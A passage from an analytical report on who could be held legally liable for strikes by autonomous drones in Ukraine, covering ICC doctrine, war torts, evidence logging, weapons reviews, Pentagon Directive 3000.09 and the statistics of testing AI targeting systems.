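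The prosecutor would have to prove that the station was civilian and that the accused knew this. A petrol station becomes a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it brings a definite military advantage, for instance because army trucks refuel there. Nothing public suggests that this station was a military objective, and Kramer calls the petrol station equipment that Russia has aimed at in these trials civilian objects. But it can be hard to settle whether a target was civilian. Euromaidan Press' *Repeated Russian missile-targeting failures may themselves violate the laws of war* discusses an investigation that examined four Russian strikes and found a war crime in only one, the attack on a Kramatorsk pizzeria that killed 13 people in June 2023. A lawyer it interviewed said that soldiers had been present at all four places, some of them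 off duty.

If army trucks did refuel in Zaporizhzhia, the charge would change to launching a disproportionate attack. The prosecutor would then have to prove that the accused knew the civilian harm would be clearly excessive, which is much harder to show.

Identifying the accused is also difficult. The officials who examined the drone's computer have not mentioned finding any names. The person who typed in the destination may have been a technician who got it from someone else and was told it was an army fuel point. A technician who believed that would have a defence.

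The launch crew are harder to convict. A pilot who flies an FPV drone into a market trader has watched the trader on the way in, but a crew that releases a programmed drone from a field may not know where it is going. The prosecutor would need messages, a briefing or a witness to show that they knew. If they did, they could be liable as joint perpetrators or as knowing contributors to the unit's plan. An order from above would excuse them only if they did not know it was illegal and its illegality was not obvious. They could be liable only for the launch, because the drone had no antenna and they could not have stopped it afterwards.

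Their commander is liable under Article 25 for ordering the attack if the prosecutor proves the same knowledge. If no record of an order survives, the prosecutor could instead use Article 28, but would have to show that the person who chose the station committed a crime, that the commander controlled that person, and that the commander knew or should have known about the crime. Ukraine says the tests had been going on since May, and Meduza reports that Russia launched the drones in waves. A commander could therefore hardly claim not to know about the tests, but might still claim to have been told that the targets were military.

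The internal documents that would settle who is responsible are in Russia. Still, the ICC has issued arrest warrants for Sergei Shoigu, Russia's former defence minister, and General Valery Gerasimov over attacks on Ukraine's power grid. The International Bar Association's *Strategy of darkness* calls these cases a pivotal shift in how the court deals with targets that serve both civilians and the army. The warrants suggest that prosecutors can build a case against senior commanders from the pattern of attacks, although no trial has tested the evidence.

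The developer who trained the software to recognise propane tanks would be a helper at most. Armies store fuel in tanks too, so the training alone does not show that the developer wanted to help anyone attack a civilian petrol station. The case would be much stronger with evidence that the same person had loaded pictures of streets in Zaporizhzhia, or had read reports of the earlier tests and adjusted the software afterwards. In 2014, Tim McFarland and Tim McCormack asked whether developers of autonomous weapons could be liable for war crimes. They saw another obstacle, which is that a war crime must be connected to an armed conflict and developers often finish their work in peacetime. This obstacle would not protect someone who trained this drone's software after 2022.

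People who supplied recordings are even less likely to be legally responsible. One expert thinks the drone learned in virtual reality, so its training may not have used any recordings. If it did, a pilot whose old videos were included would almost certainly lack the purpose the law requires, and a prosecutor would also struggle to show that those particular videos affected the attack.

A supplier who keeps delivering drones after their use in apparent war crimes becomes public knowledge can no longer plead ignorance. Practice Source's *Iranian Officials’ Legal Liability in Russia’s Drone War on Ukraine* describes a legal study which argues that Russia's Shahed attacks meet the tests for war crimes and crimes against humanity. The article also lists earlier Iranian deliveries of attack drones to armed groups and repressive governments, which could help to show how officials in Tehran expected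 the drones to be used. Even so, a supplier who knew about the attacks but wanted only the money may escape liability at the ICC, which requires that the supplier meant to help the crime, unless the prosecutor can prove that the supplier knowingly contributed to a group's plan.

Russia's own liability is the simplest to establish. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a state at war is responsible for everything its armed forces do and must pay compensation for violations. Ukraine would need to show that Russian forces launched the drone and that the attack broke the laws of war, but not who programmed it. Finding a court that can hear the case is harder. Russia has not accepted the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, and the European Court of Human Rights cannot hear complaints about what Russia has done since September 2022. In 2023 the Council of Europe set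 up a register where victims can record their losses, but the register does not pay compensation.

Another state would be responsible for aiding Russia only if it knew the circumstances of the wrongful act, and some lawyers think it must also have intended to help. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that Ukrainian intelligence found the same Nvidia computer in a new Russian cruise missile in August, with markings from March 2025. By then, sweeping Western export restrictions were in force. Ukraine says about 60% of the foreign parts in Russian weapons arrive through China. But a private reseller's shipment isn't an act of the Chinese state, and a cheap robotics computer has many innocent uses. The more promising claim is that a government failed in its duty under the Geneva Conventions to ensure that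 others respect them, but as Bo and colleagues point out, states have never agreed how much that duty requires.

Even a strong criminal case may not put anyone in prison. In June 2026 Ukrainian prosecutors named ten Russian drone operators as suspects in their absence over attacks on civilians in the Kherson region. Slugger O'Toole's *Why a treaty on killer robots would not stop human safaris* (2026) argues that the process can go no further because the ICC has no realistic prospect of getting a defendant, and the new special tribunal for the crime of aggression deals only with leaders and the decision to invade. That is slightly too pessimistic, because Ukrainian courts can convict defendants in their absence. A conviction would limit where they could safely travel and put the facts on record for the families.

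### If the software picks the wrong tank

In a version of this case with one fact changed, the same people send the same drone to an army fuel depot, which is a lawful target. A civilian petrol station stands 200 metres away, and the software picks a fuel tank there instead. The explosion kills three people.

The Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for international law, describes a similar case in a summary of work by the legal scholar Marta Bo. An autonomous weapon meant to attack a tank hits a bus full of civilians. Nobody in either example directed an attack against civilians in the ordinary sense, so prosecutors can't bring the charge that worked best in Zaporizhzhia.

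| Who | What the case would require | Where it would probably fail |
|---|---|---|
| The person who programmed the destination | Near-certainty that the drone would pick a civilian tank or, under Additional Protocol I, acceptance of a serious risk | The test results looked good, or nobody showed them to this person |
| The launch crew | The same knowledge | They knew less about the software than anyone |
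| The commander | An order given with that knowledge, or a failure to prevent a subordinate's crime | If no subordinate committed a crime, Article 28 does not apply |
| The developer | A purpose of helping someone commit a crime, or knowledge of a group's plan to commit one | Nobody planned a crime, and careless work is not enough |
| Suppliers of recordings | The same, and a link between the recordings and the mistake | Nobody planned a crime, and thousands of other recordings shaped the model too |
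| The state | A failure to take feasible precautions, or the use of a weapon that it could not aim | The state calls the mistake an unforeseeable accident |

An officer's liability would depend largely on how likely the mistake was. Suppose the army had tested the drone 100 times near a mixture of military and civilian tanks. If it picked a civilian tank in 97 tests, an officer who had read the results knew what would happen in the ordinary course of events and could be guilty even under the Rome Statute. If it did so in 30 tests, the officer was reckless at worst, which may be enough under Additional Protocol I but probably not at the ICC. If it did so in three, the officer could reasonably argue that the attack was lawful.

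Yet an officer who launches 100 such drones has a 95% chance of hitting at least one civilian tank, since 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ is about 0.95. The officer knows almost for certain that some civilians will suffer, but not which ones or when. Criminal courts normally judge one attack at a time, so this knowledge may count for little in any single trial. It should count for more when a state decides whether to use the weapon at all.

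A weapon with a high enough error rate is unlawful in itself, because nobody can direct it at a specific target. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, asks whether an error rate of 50% or 70% would be high enough and finds wide disagreement.

The commander's legal position gets worse after the first mistake. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) raises the question of whether a wrongful attack by one robot would put a commander on notice about every other robot with the same programming. It should when drones carry identical copies of a network, because each copy will make the same error if it receives the same picture, whereas one soldier's error is little evidence of what another soldier will do. A commander who has read the report of the first mistake and launches the next drone near another petrol station is taking a known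 risk. The commander would have to be charged with their own recklessness, because there is still no crime by a subordinate.

If the link were working, an operator who watched the drone turn towards the civilian station and did nothing might also be criminally liable. Additional Protocol I requires states to punish grave breaches that result from a failure to act, when the person had a duty to act. The Rome Statute has no such general provision, because the governments that drafted it could not agree on one. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) explains that liability can depend on how the crime is defined. A person can commit a crime that consists of causing deaths by letting them happen, but someone who merely fails to stop an attack has arguably not committed the crime of directing one.

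This gives an army an incentive to leave out the antenna, which removes both the chance to stop a bad attack and the person who might be prosecuted for not stopping it. The best legal answer is to judge the decision to leave out the antenna in its own right. If the army could have fitted a link and used it at that place, leaving it out may breach the duty to take feasible precautions. In heavy jamming, though, the link might have been useless, and the army would argue that its only feasible alternative was not to attack.

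A state can't escape responsibility simply because its soldiers meant well. Volodymyr Hryshko, an expert quoted by Euromaidan Press, argues that repeatedly failing to take feasible precautions may be a violation "regardless of whether civilian harm was specifically intended". Hitting the wrong tank once may be an accident, but after five such strikes with no change to the software, a claim against the state no longer depends on proving what anyone intended.

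The same rules apply to Ukraine's reported test near Chasiv Yar. If the ten quadcopters killed two Russian soldiers who were still fighting, the killings were lawful. If nobody checked the area for civilians, Ukraine may have broken the rule on precautions without anyone committing a war crime, because no civilian died. According to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, the defence ministry's current rules forbid fully autonomous operation and require people to verify targets. An officer who ignored such a rule and killed civilians would find it hard to claim they didn't know the risk.

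### Do the existing rules leave a gap?

Human Rights Watch argues that autonomous weapons can leave nobody liable for an unlawful attack, and its argument fits well with the case of the petrol station near the depot. A machine can't be guilty because it has no intentions. The operator is guilty only if he used it to commit a crime. Command responsibility doesn't apply because it requires a guilty subordinate. A robot could therefore commit unlawful acts repeatedly, with nobody liable, until a commander receives some warning.

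The argument fits Zaporizhzhia much less well. Human Rights Watch had in mind a weapon that selects targets across a whole battlefield, while this one reportedly went where people sent it. If they knew the station was civilian, a human subordinate committed a crime and the commander can be held responsible for it. Human Rights Watch also used a stricter test of knowledge, under which the commander must already have received some alarming information. The Rome Statute's "should have known" standard is easier to prove against military officers.

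Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law, makes a more general objection in the article to which Bo replies. Lawyers have long accepted that soldiers commit no crime if they honestly mistake a civilian vehicle for a tank or if their normally reliable missile malfunctions. He argues that the responsibility gap for machines is a concern only if it is larger than the one for human soldiers, and that machines that recognise targets better should make it smaller.

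Bo accepts that the older gap exists but not that it is inevitable. She doubts that anyone can make Heller's comparison, because armies publish no reliable error rates for human targeting. She also thinks the comparison misdescribes the cause of most mistakes. A labeller mislabels a picture, a tester misses the effect, an officer trusts the result, and each can blame somebody else. As of May 2025, she knew of no prosecution for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or an AI targeting system. She expects future cases to depend less on who fired than on who failed to supervise and which risks that person could foresee.

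She identifies a real problem, but her reply doesn't entirely refute Heller's argument. If a machine did kill fewer civilians by mistake, fewer families would be left with no one to hold responsible, even if each remaining case were harder to investigate. But neither side has the evidence about error rates that his argument requires.

Recklessness may not fill the gap, although many national courts could apply it and international tribunals have accepted it for attacks on civilians. Bo's *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021) examines a related standard, under which the accused foresees a likely result and accepts it. The Asser Institute's summary of the article, *New publication*, reports that even this lower standard would fail in most situations where people and machines select targets together. An operator who has seen the software get 200 targets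 right may stop considering that it could be wrong about the next one, and so would not have accepted that risk.

That argument is strong for the operator, who has a few seconds and a screen, but weaker for the officials who read the test reports months earlier. They had time to notice the risk, and a prosecutor could point to the page that described it. A law against recklessness would therefore apply more easily to the people who approved the weapon than to those who used it, provided that the law allowed for the approvers' distance from the attack.

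A negligence standard would cover still more cases, and some countries already punish negligence in war. But ordinary manslaughter law is a poor substitute, because lawful combatants cannot be prosecuted for violence that complies with the law of war. There is also good reason to be cautious about letting courts imprison soldiers for every careless mistake, since soldiers decide quickly and with bad information, while courts have time to deliberate.

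Suing for damages avoids the problem of intent but faces other obstacles. Human Rights Watch examined American law, which it considered relatively favourable to victims, and found that the military is immune from claims over combat, harm in foreign countries and policy decisions, which probably include its choice of weapons. A contractor that followed the government's specifications and did not mislead it is also largely immune. Even without these immunities, a victim's family would have to prove a defect in software that experts struggle to interpret.

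The American legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, quoted by Bo, says the law of armed conflict "has a built-in accountability gap". She proposes "war torts" as a way around it. A tort is a wrong for which the law orders compensation instead of punishment. States would pay for civilian harm in war, including some harm from attacks that broke no rule. A family whose relatives died because the software picked the wrong tank could seek compensation without having to find a guilty officer.

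Human Rights Watch objects that compensation without fault is not accountability, because it carries no condemnation and may not deter anyone. Deterrence depends partly on the amount paid. If a state had to pay $100,000 for each civilian death, and a drone had a 3% chance of a mistake that killed three people, the expected cost would be 0.03 × 3 × $100,000, or $9,000 a launch. That is many times the price of a foam aircraft with a computer worth a few hundred dollars, so a defence ministry would have a financial reason to reduce the error rate. This works only if the state pays, and a state that could write off the cost as a normal expense of war might carry on. War torts would suit the accident near the depot, where punishment seems unfair, but paying the families is no substitute for a trial after a deliberate attack on a petrol station.

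### What a video can prove

The legal tests described so far can be applied only if somebody can find out what happened. With remotely flown drones, the attackers have often supplied the evidence themselves. In May 2025 the United Nations Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine found that Russian drone attacks on civilians in and around Kherson amounted to the crime against humanity of murder. It relied partly on videos filmed by the drone units and posted on Russian Telegram channels. The footage showed what the operators could see and, together with witnesses' accounts, established a pattern of attacks.

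*Legal Assessment of an FPV Drone Attack* (Krikunenko, 2026) describes an example of this kind of evidence, a video of a drone chasing a 52-year-old market trader in Kherson in August 2026. The man survived and said he had held up his vegetables to show the operator that he was a civilian. Russian channels did not deny the attack but claimed, without evidence, that he had links to the army.

Krikunenko warns that a camera alone does not prove a deliberate attack on a civilian. But if a drone follows one man through several turns with no military object in sight, that is good evidence that somebody chose him. Documentation groups had recorded 4,137 FPV attacks by 11 August 2026, of which 1,717 had killed, injured or otherwise harmed people. With that many records, prosecutors can compare attacks to see whether the same unit keeps making the same supposed mistake.

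A drone without a link produces no such video for its own side to post. Small Wars Journal warns that attacks of this kind may leave no operator logs or video feeds, which makes violations harder to verify and easier to deny. Even if investigators recovered the onboard video, it would show only that the software kept recognising the target, whereas video of a chase flown by a person shows that the person kept wanting to hit it.

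Evidence of intent therefore has to come from before the launch. The orders, the destination file, the list of target types and the test reports would show what people knew and wanted. In Zaporizhzhia, some of this evidence was on the drone. If the drone had burned, investigators would have had fragments, witnesses and perhaps footage from a street camera, like the one that filmed an FPV drone chasing a person in Sumy that August. They could have shown that a drone struck near a petrol station, but probably not that anyone had sent it there.

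### Could stored records replace the operator?

An army could preserve most of the missing evidence on the ground. Before each launch, it would need to record the destination, the permitted area and target types, the model version, who approved the attack, and what they had been told about civilians nearby. For each model version, it would also keep the test results and a list of the training images with their labels.

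The army doesn't have to publish the file immediately. Before the attack, it can use a program to compute a short string of characters from the file, called a hash, and give the hash to an outside body. In practice, any change to the file would change the hash, so the army can keep the file secret and still show years later that nobody has rewritten it. The hash doesn't show that the file was truthful to begin with.

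In a legal case, the approval would identify a defendant, and the test report would show what risk that person had accepted, provided that the person had signed to confirm reading it. If investigators had the last camera image, they could repeat the machine's part of the decision by running the image through the stored model to see which object it marked as a tank. They could then remove the tank from the picture, or add a person next to it, and see whether the result changed. The training list would show whether anyone had given the model examples of civilian petrol stations to leave alone.

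Without the last image, investigators could run the model only on similar scenes. That might show that it confuses civilian and military tanks in 30% of cases, but not why it chose this target. The image could survive in a protected memory unit on the drone, like an airliner's flight recorder, but the unit would add weight and cost to a weapon designed to explode. A second drone could film the attack. The attacking drone could also transmit its final images, but sending radio signals would make it easier to find, and jamming may block them.

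The Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026) describes what a good onboard log could contain: whether the sensors agreed, the probability the system assigned to its identification, what that probability was based on, and whether it fluctuated before settling. It also warns that, however good the logging, if an enemy has slowly fed the system false information, the log will be complete and consistent but wrong. It therefore recommends that armies record where their data came from and how they checked it.

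When drones attack as a group, the record must also include the rule that combines their separate readings. Each drone may attack only when its own threshold is met, or a leader may choose the target and the rest follow, so that one wrong identification sends them all to the same place. Engineers choose the rule long before launch. The group of about six that flew at Zaporizhzhia may have worked in either way, or each drone may have ignored the others. If they followed a leader, an investigator who examined only the drone that killed three people might miss the computer that chose the target.

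Records of this kind would help an honest army investigate its own mistakes, but a dishonest army can get rid of them. Ukraine's reported test near Chasiv Yar sent back no video. In the blog post *Autonomous Lethal Drones*, geopolemic finds it odd that anyone would test a weapon without collecting data on how it performed. An army that wants to improve its drones has reason to keep such data, whatever the law requires.

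The essay *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War* proposes a mechanism for assigning accountability when no individual can bear it and the forensic evidence is unreliable. A version for records could require a state that launched an autonomous weapon and cannot produce the agreed files to pay as if it had broken the law. A court could not convict a soldier on that basis, because the prosecutor must prove guilt. But the rule would be fair to a state, because the state chose to remove the link and the operator, and only it could have kept a record in their place.

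## How weapons with learned behaviour are tested and approved

An officer who launches a drone knowing that it chose civilian targets in 30 of 100 tests is in a worse legal position than one whose army never tested it. An army that worried only about prosecutions would therefore have a reason not to test. International law partly counters this incentive by requiring states to examine new weapons before using them, and several armies have added rules for weapons that contain AI. These rules specify in detail who must test and approve a weapon, but set no limit on how often it may be wrong.

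### A legal duty with no set method

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that develops, buys or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers call this a weapons review. The duty binds the parties to the protocol, including Russia, Ukraine and Britain. The United States, Israel and Turkey have not joined, though the Pentagon's own policy requires legal reviews. The Red Cross argues that every state must review its weapons, because a state that doesn't cannot know whether it is obeying the law, but not every government accepts this.

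Article 36 does not prescribe a method for reviewing a weapon or require a state to publish the result, and no outside body checks the review. Nobody outside Russia can tell whether a lawyer there examined the type of drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia.

For an artillery shell, the reviewer mainly needs to know what the explosion does and how widely the shells scatter, and neither changes much from one country to the next. A drone that selects its own targets may be accurate in a desert but dangerous in a town, so the reviewer needs error rates for the places where the army will use it. It may be sensible to approve the drone only for certain settings, such as against ships on the open sea but not in a harbour. Such a limit protects people only if the crew launching the drone knows about it.

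### Who must approve an American autonomous weapon

The Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and revised it in 2023. The revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24, adding ethical principles, a flowchart and a working group to help officials through the review process. Breaking Defense found that the revision set no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons, but turned a vague review into a procedure officials could follow.

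Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before the forces receive it. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The research chief joins them for the first and the acquisition chief for the second. The officials must verify, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that the weapon will stop or ask an operator for input if it can't complete an attack within the intended time and area.

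The Department of Defense exempts several kinds of weapon from this senior review. The exemptions would work roughly as follows for drones like those in Ukraine.

| Weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| FPV drone with terminal guidance | No | An operator selects the target |
| Interceptor that picks out incoming drones to protect a staffed base, with an operator who can stop it | No | The directive exempts supervised defence against equipment |
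| The same interceptor with nobody able to stop it | Yes | The exemption requires supervision |
| Drone that searches an area and attacks soldiers | Yes | It selects its own targets, and they are people |
| Drone sent to a fuel depot, where it picks a tank | Unclear | The depot's tanks may or may not count as a group that an operator selected |

Whether the last drone needs the senior review depends on the same unclear phrase about target groups that makes the American definition hard to apply. An army in a hurry could avoid the review by arguing that the person who chose the depot also chose the tanks.

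The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but the weapon must still be tested and reviewed by lawyers. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to limit its use of waivers and make its reviews transparent, and noted that the directive doesn't bind the CIA, which has used armed drones extensively. According to Just Security, there were no known reports as of July 2026 that the United States had deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, so there is little public evidence of how strict the review is in practice.

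Weapons that are exempt from the senior review must still pass realistic tests, including tests against an enemy who adapts, but the standards are loose. The directive requires designers to minimise failures and defines this as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", without giving a figure. Operators must also be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to Just Security, American diplomats said in 2016 that this phrase was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the situation. That is reasonable for a policy that covers both missile defence and small drones, but it leaves testers without a measurable standard for human judgment.

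### Britain and NATO

Britain's main rules are in JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI that the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It covers AI throughout the armed forces, from office software to weapons. Each defence organisation must appoint a senior person to answer for its use of AI, and riskier projects need approval from more senior people. Military lawyers carry out the Article 36 review separately. This should help an investigator find out who accepted a risk, but whoever approves the project still has to decide what error rate to accept.

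NATO's published documents are more general. In 2021 its members agreed on six principles for military AI, including lawfulness, reliability and traceability. They later set up a board to turn these principles into a standard for certifying AI. A revised strategy in 2024 called for shared testing facilities. Each member still approves its own weapons, so one government could accept a drone that another had rejected.

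### Testing something that nobody wrote

If a programmer writes the rule "attack the nearest tank", a tester can read it and ask what happens when the nearest tank is parked outside a hospital. A neural network has no such rule to read, so testers have to infer what it has learned from how it behaves on examples. *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), the US Department of Defense's manual on testing systems with AI, acknowledges that the logic of these systems comes from patterns in their training data.

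The manual requires those examples to come from an independent test set that shares none with the training data and that the developers never receive. The set must include both familiar conditions and unfamiliar ones, such as a new season or type of camouflage. Testers must also have access to the training data so they can see how much the two sets differ.

For drone video, it isn't enough to require that the training and test sets share no examples. If frame 4,000 of a flight goes into the training set and frame 4,001 into the test set, the rule is met, but the two pictures are almost identical. A network could score very well by remembering a tree line from that flight. Testers should therefore put all the footage from a flight into the same set, and preferably all the footage from a place or month. The manual suggests measuring how different the test set is from the training set, which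 should expose this mistake.

A foreign army would struggle to meet the manual's requirements for a model trained in Avengers Labs, because the footage stays with Ukraine's defence ministry. The army's testers would have to inspect the training frames in Kyiv or trust the ministry's description of them. The ministry could, however, set aside footage of some flights that no company may train on and test every finished model on it.

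Testers cannot tell how a weapon will behave by measuring its network alone. Suppose a recogniser wrongly marks a harmless vehicle as a tank in 1% of frames, and a drone watches the vehicle for ten seconds, or 300 frames at 30 frames a second. If errors occur independently and the drone attacks after a single mark, the chance of a wrongful attack is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Requiring ten marks in a row would almost eliminate such attacks. But a tractor under a camouflage net may look like a tank in every frame, in which case requiring ten marks hardly helps. Testers have to examine the recogniser, the attack rule and the aircraft together, as the manual requires.

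Recorded flights are good enough for testing recognition because the software's answer doesn't affect the next frame. Testing learned steering requires a simulator or real flights. A drone that turns too late sees a different picture a moment later, and its errors can compound, but a recording continues along the pilot's route. For the same reason, recordings are not enough to test a selector that decides whether to go closer and look again.

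When software keeps a person in charge of the attack, the tests have to include that person. The manual requires testers to evaluate how well users can predict what a system will do and whether they notice when it does something unexpected. Testers could plant wrong labels on the screen and count how many the operator accepts. If software labels 100 harmless vehicles as tanks, and operators accept 10 of the labels in a quiet test room but 60 under fire, approval based on the quiet test would greatly overstate how reliable the human check is.

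The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which software learns from examples labelled with the right answers. Behaviour cloning is a form of supervised learning in which the pilot's command serves as the right answer. The manual excludes reinforcement learning until test methods mature, although many drone researchers now prefer it to copying pilots. The directive's general test requirements still apply to weapons trained this way, but testers have less guidance on how to meet them.

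In 2025 the Pentagon added guidebooks for tests during development. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (Department of Defense, 2025) covers AI in general, and another guidebook (Department of Defense, 2025) covers autonomous systems. The Pentagon's development-test office explains in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that the methods and tools are still emerging and that many AI components have become hard to test comprehensively.

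### Three thousand clean trials

An army can say with 95% confidence that a drone attacks the wrong object less than once in 1,000 attacks if the drone completes 3,000 independent trials without a failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance of 3,000 trials without a failure is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. In general, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is about 3/n.

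| Trials, all without a failure | Failure rate that the army can rule out with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | More than about 1 in 10 |
| 300 | More than about 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | More than about 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | More than about 1 in 10,000 |

If one trial fails, the army needs about 4,700 in total to support the same claim. In a smaller test with three wrong choices in 100 trials, the observed error rate is 3%, but the true rate could be nearly 8%.

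A weapon also has to be much better than the standard to pass reliably. One that fails once in 3,000 attacks has only a 37% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure, even though its failure rate is a third of what the standard allows. One that fails once in 10,000 attacks has a 74% chance. Developers who know this will be tempted to repeat a failed test until the weapon passes, so the army should record every attempt.

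Three thousand frames from one flight are not 3,000 independent trials, and neither are 3,000 flights if testers fly 30 at each of 100 places and failures depend mostly on the place. In the worst case, such a test contains only 100 independent trials and cannot rule out a failure rate of 3%. Trials also have to include the danger they are meant to measure. If a civilian is near the target in one flight out of 20, an army would need 60,000 ordinary flights to get 3,000 with a civilian nearby. Testers would do better to stage the situation with actors or dummies and have the drone break off before impact.

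At 15 minutes a flight, 3,000 staged flights would take ten crews about nine working days. An army can manage that once, but it would have to start again with each new version of the software. Retraining a network can change its answers anywhere, including in scenes that the old version handled correctly. According to the manual, even two training runs on the same data may produce different models. Testers can quickly run a new recogniser on 3,000 stored scenes, but they would have to fly again to check the steering.

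The American rules deal with this only partly. The directive requires tests showing that engineers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's autonomous functions with new data, which lets them correct mistakes. But each correction also makes earlier tests weaker evidence that the weapon is safe. A new senior review is necessary only if the algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from what officials approved. It is unclear whether retraining counts as a substantial change to the algorithm, because the training program may stay the same while all the numbers inside the network change. An army that used something like Russia's Mushtra-E, which retrains recognition models on a unit's own images, would need to settle this before the first update.

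The calculation also assumes that the weapon will meet the same mixture of situations in battle as in the trials, but an enemy will try to change that mixture. If an arrangement of nets and wreckage that fools the software appears in one random scene out of 5,000, a series of 3,000 trials may well miss it. An enemy who discovers the arrangement can build it beside every bridge. The manual therefore requires an independent test set that grows over time, and tests in which people try to deceive the software or corrupt its training data.

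Even a rate of 1 wrongful strike in 1,000 may be too high. At that rate, about 820 of the roughly 820,000 strikes that Ukraine verified in 2025 would have been wrongful.

### Compared with whom?

Supporters of autonomous weapons often argue that a machine only has to do better than a human operator. Suppose that in 1,000 situations with a civilian nearby, an average crew wrongly attacks 20 times, the best crew 5 times and the software 10 times. The software would make half as many mistakes as the average crew but twice as many as the best.

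The average crew is the fairer comparison if that crew would otherwise fly the mission. But an attacker must take all feasible precautions, so if the best crew is available and there is no hurry, an officer would struggle to justify sending the software. While the video link works, it is often better to have an average crew use the software to point out people they might overlook. Together they may make fewer mistakes than the software or even the best crew alone.

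Armies don't publish the error rates of their human crews, and measuring them would take about as much work as testing the machine. An army would need about 2,300 trials each of the crews and the machine to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 20 and 10 mistakes per 1,000 trials, at the usual level of statistical confidence. The crews would have to see the same kinds of scene through the same camera and know that some scenes were traps. They would probably be more careful than in battle, which would make the machine look worse compared with the crews than it is.

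A lower error rate also doesn't guarantee fewer victims. If crews make 20 mistakes in 1,000 attacks near civilians, and each mistake kills one person, 20 people die. If cheap software halves the error rate but lets the army make 5,000 such attacks, 50 people die. The army may have good military reasons for the extra attacks, but it can't present the software as a way to protect civilians.

The law is a different kind of standard because it applies to each attack and doesn't let an army offset one victim against another. Suppose all ten of the software's mistakes are attacks on surrendering soldiers, while the crews' 20 mistakes are spread across many confusing scenes. The software makes fewer mistakes, but an army that knows about the pattern and still sends the drone against surrendering soldiers can't call the next killing an accident. Testers should therefore report separate results for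 people who are surrendering, wounded soldiers, medics, and civilians carrying tools. If each group needs 3,000 trials without a mistake, the total rises to 12,000.

Agreement with operators is an especially poor test of lawfulness, because operators sometimes attack unlawfully. In the second strike near Kupiansk, a pilot killed a wounded man. If software spared him, a test that treats the pilot's decision as correct would count that as an error. Software that perfectly matched the FPV operators who struck clearly visible buses and ambulances would strike them too.

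Someone other than the operator must therefore decide the right answer for each test scene. Lawyers and experienced soldiers could do this using the information the crew had at the time. Testers should also use later findings to choose which scenes to include, since a scene that a competent crew misjudged is a valuable test. Where the reviewers disagree, testers should record this in the test report, because a weapon shouldn't pass simply by matching the more permissive reviewer's answer.

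### Fewer testers in Washington

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which issued the manual and oversees tests of weapons in realistic conditions. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reports that the office went from 94 staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found redundant functions there that were not required by law.

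Accounts of the size of the cut differ. Military Times puts the number of civilians before the cut at 82, and CBS News at 118. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, counted 126 authorised civilian posts at the time. Some of the figures probably refer to posts and others to the people in them. Depending on the figure, the office lost between 63% and 76% of its civilians.

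In Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025), former officials said the cut might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety, because the armed services still run their own tests. The GAO later found that the cut had reduced the office's ability to oversee testing, according to a letter from Senator Warren's office (2026). The office also lost senior civilians whose rank had helped it deal with the military leaders of weapons programmes on more equal terms, which could make it harder for a tester to tell a general that a popular drone isn't ready.

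The office might not have looked at a small drone even before the cut. CBS News reports that no weapon can legally go into full production without the office's approval, but under the directive the office approves test plans only for major programmes and others placed under its oversight. A service that buys a few thousand cheap drones may be the only body that tests them.

The directive also requires AI in weapons to be consistent with a separate Pentagon plan for responsible AI. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that 29 of the plan's 64 efforts were incomplete in April 2026. The office in charge of the plan had filled three of its ten posts by February, and its working council did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. The GAO published these findings in October. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI"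 aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes how officials acknowledged in the same audit that weapons and other projects with AI do not always closely follow the Pentagon's own guidelines. The GAO examined projects that included software for recognising targets and seeing through camouflage.

The administration has pushed for faster adoption. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in January 2026 Hegseth ordered a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, and that a Senate panel has since approved its own rules on autonomous weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that President Donald Trump's June memorandum, NSPM-11, requires the Pentagon to review Directive 3000.09 every year after the initial update, which gives the directive its first fixed revision cycle.

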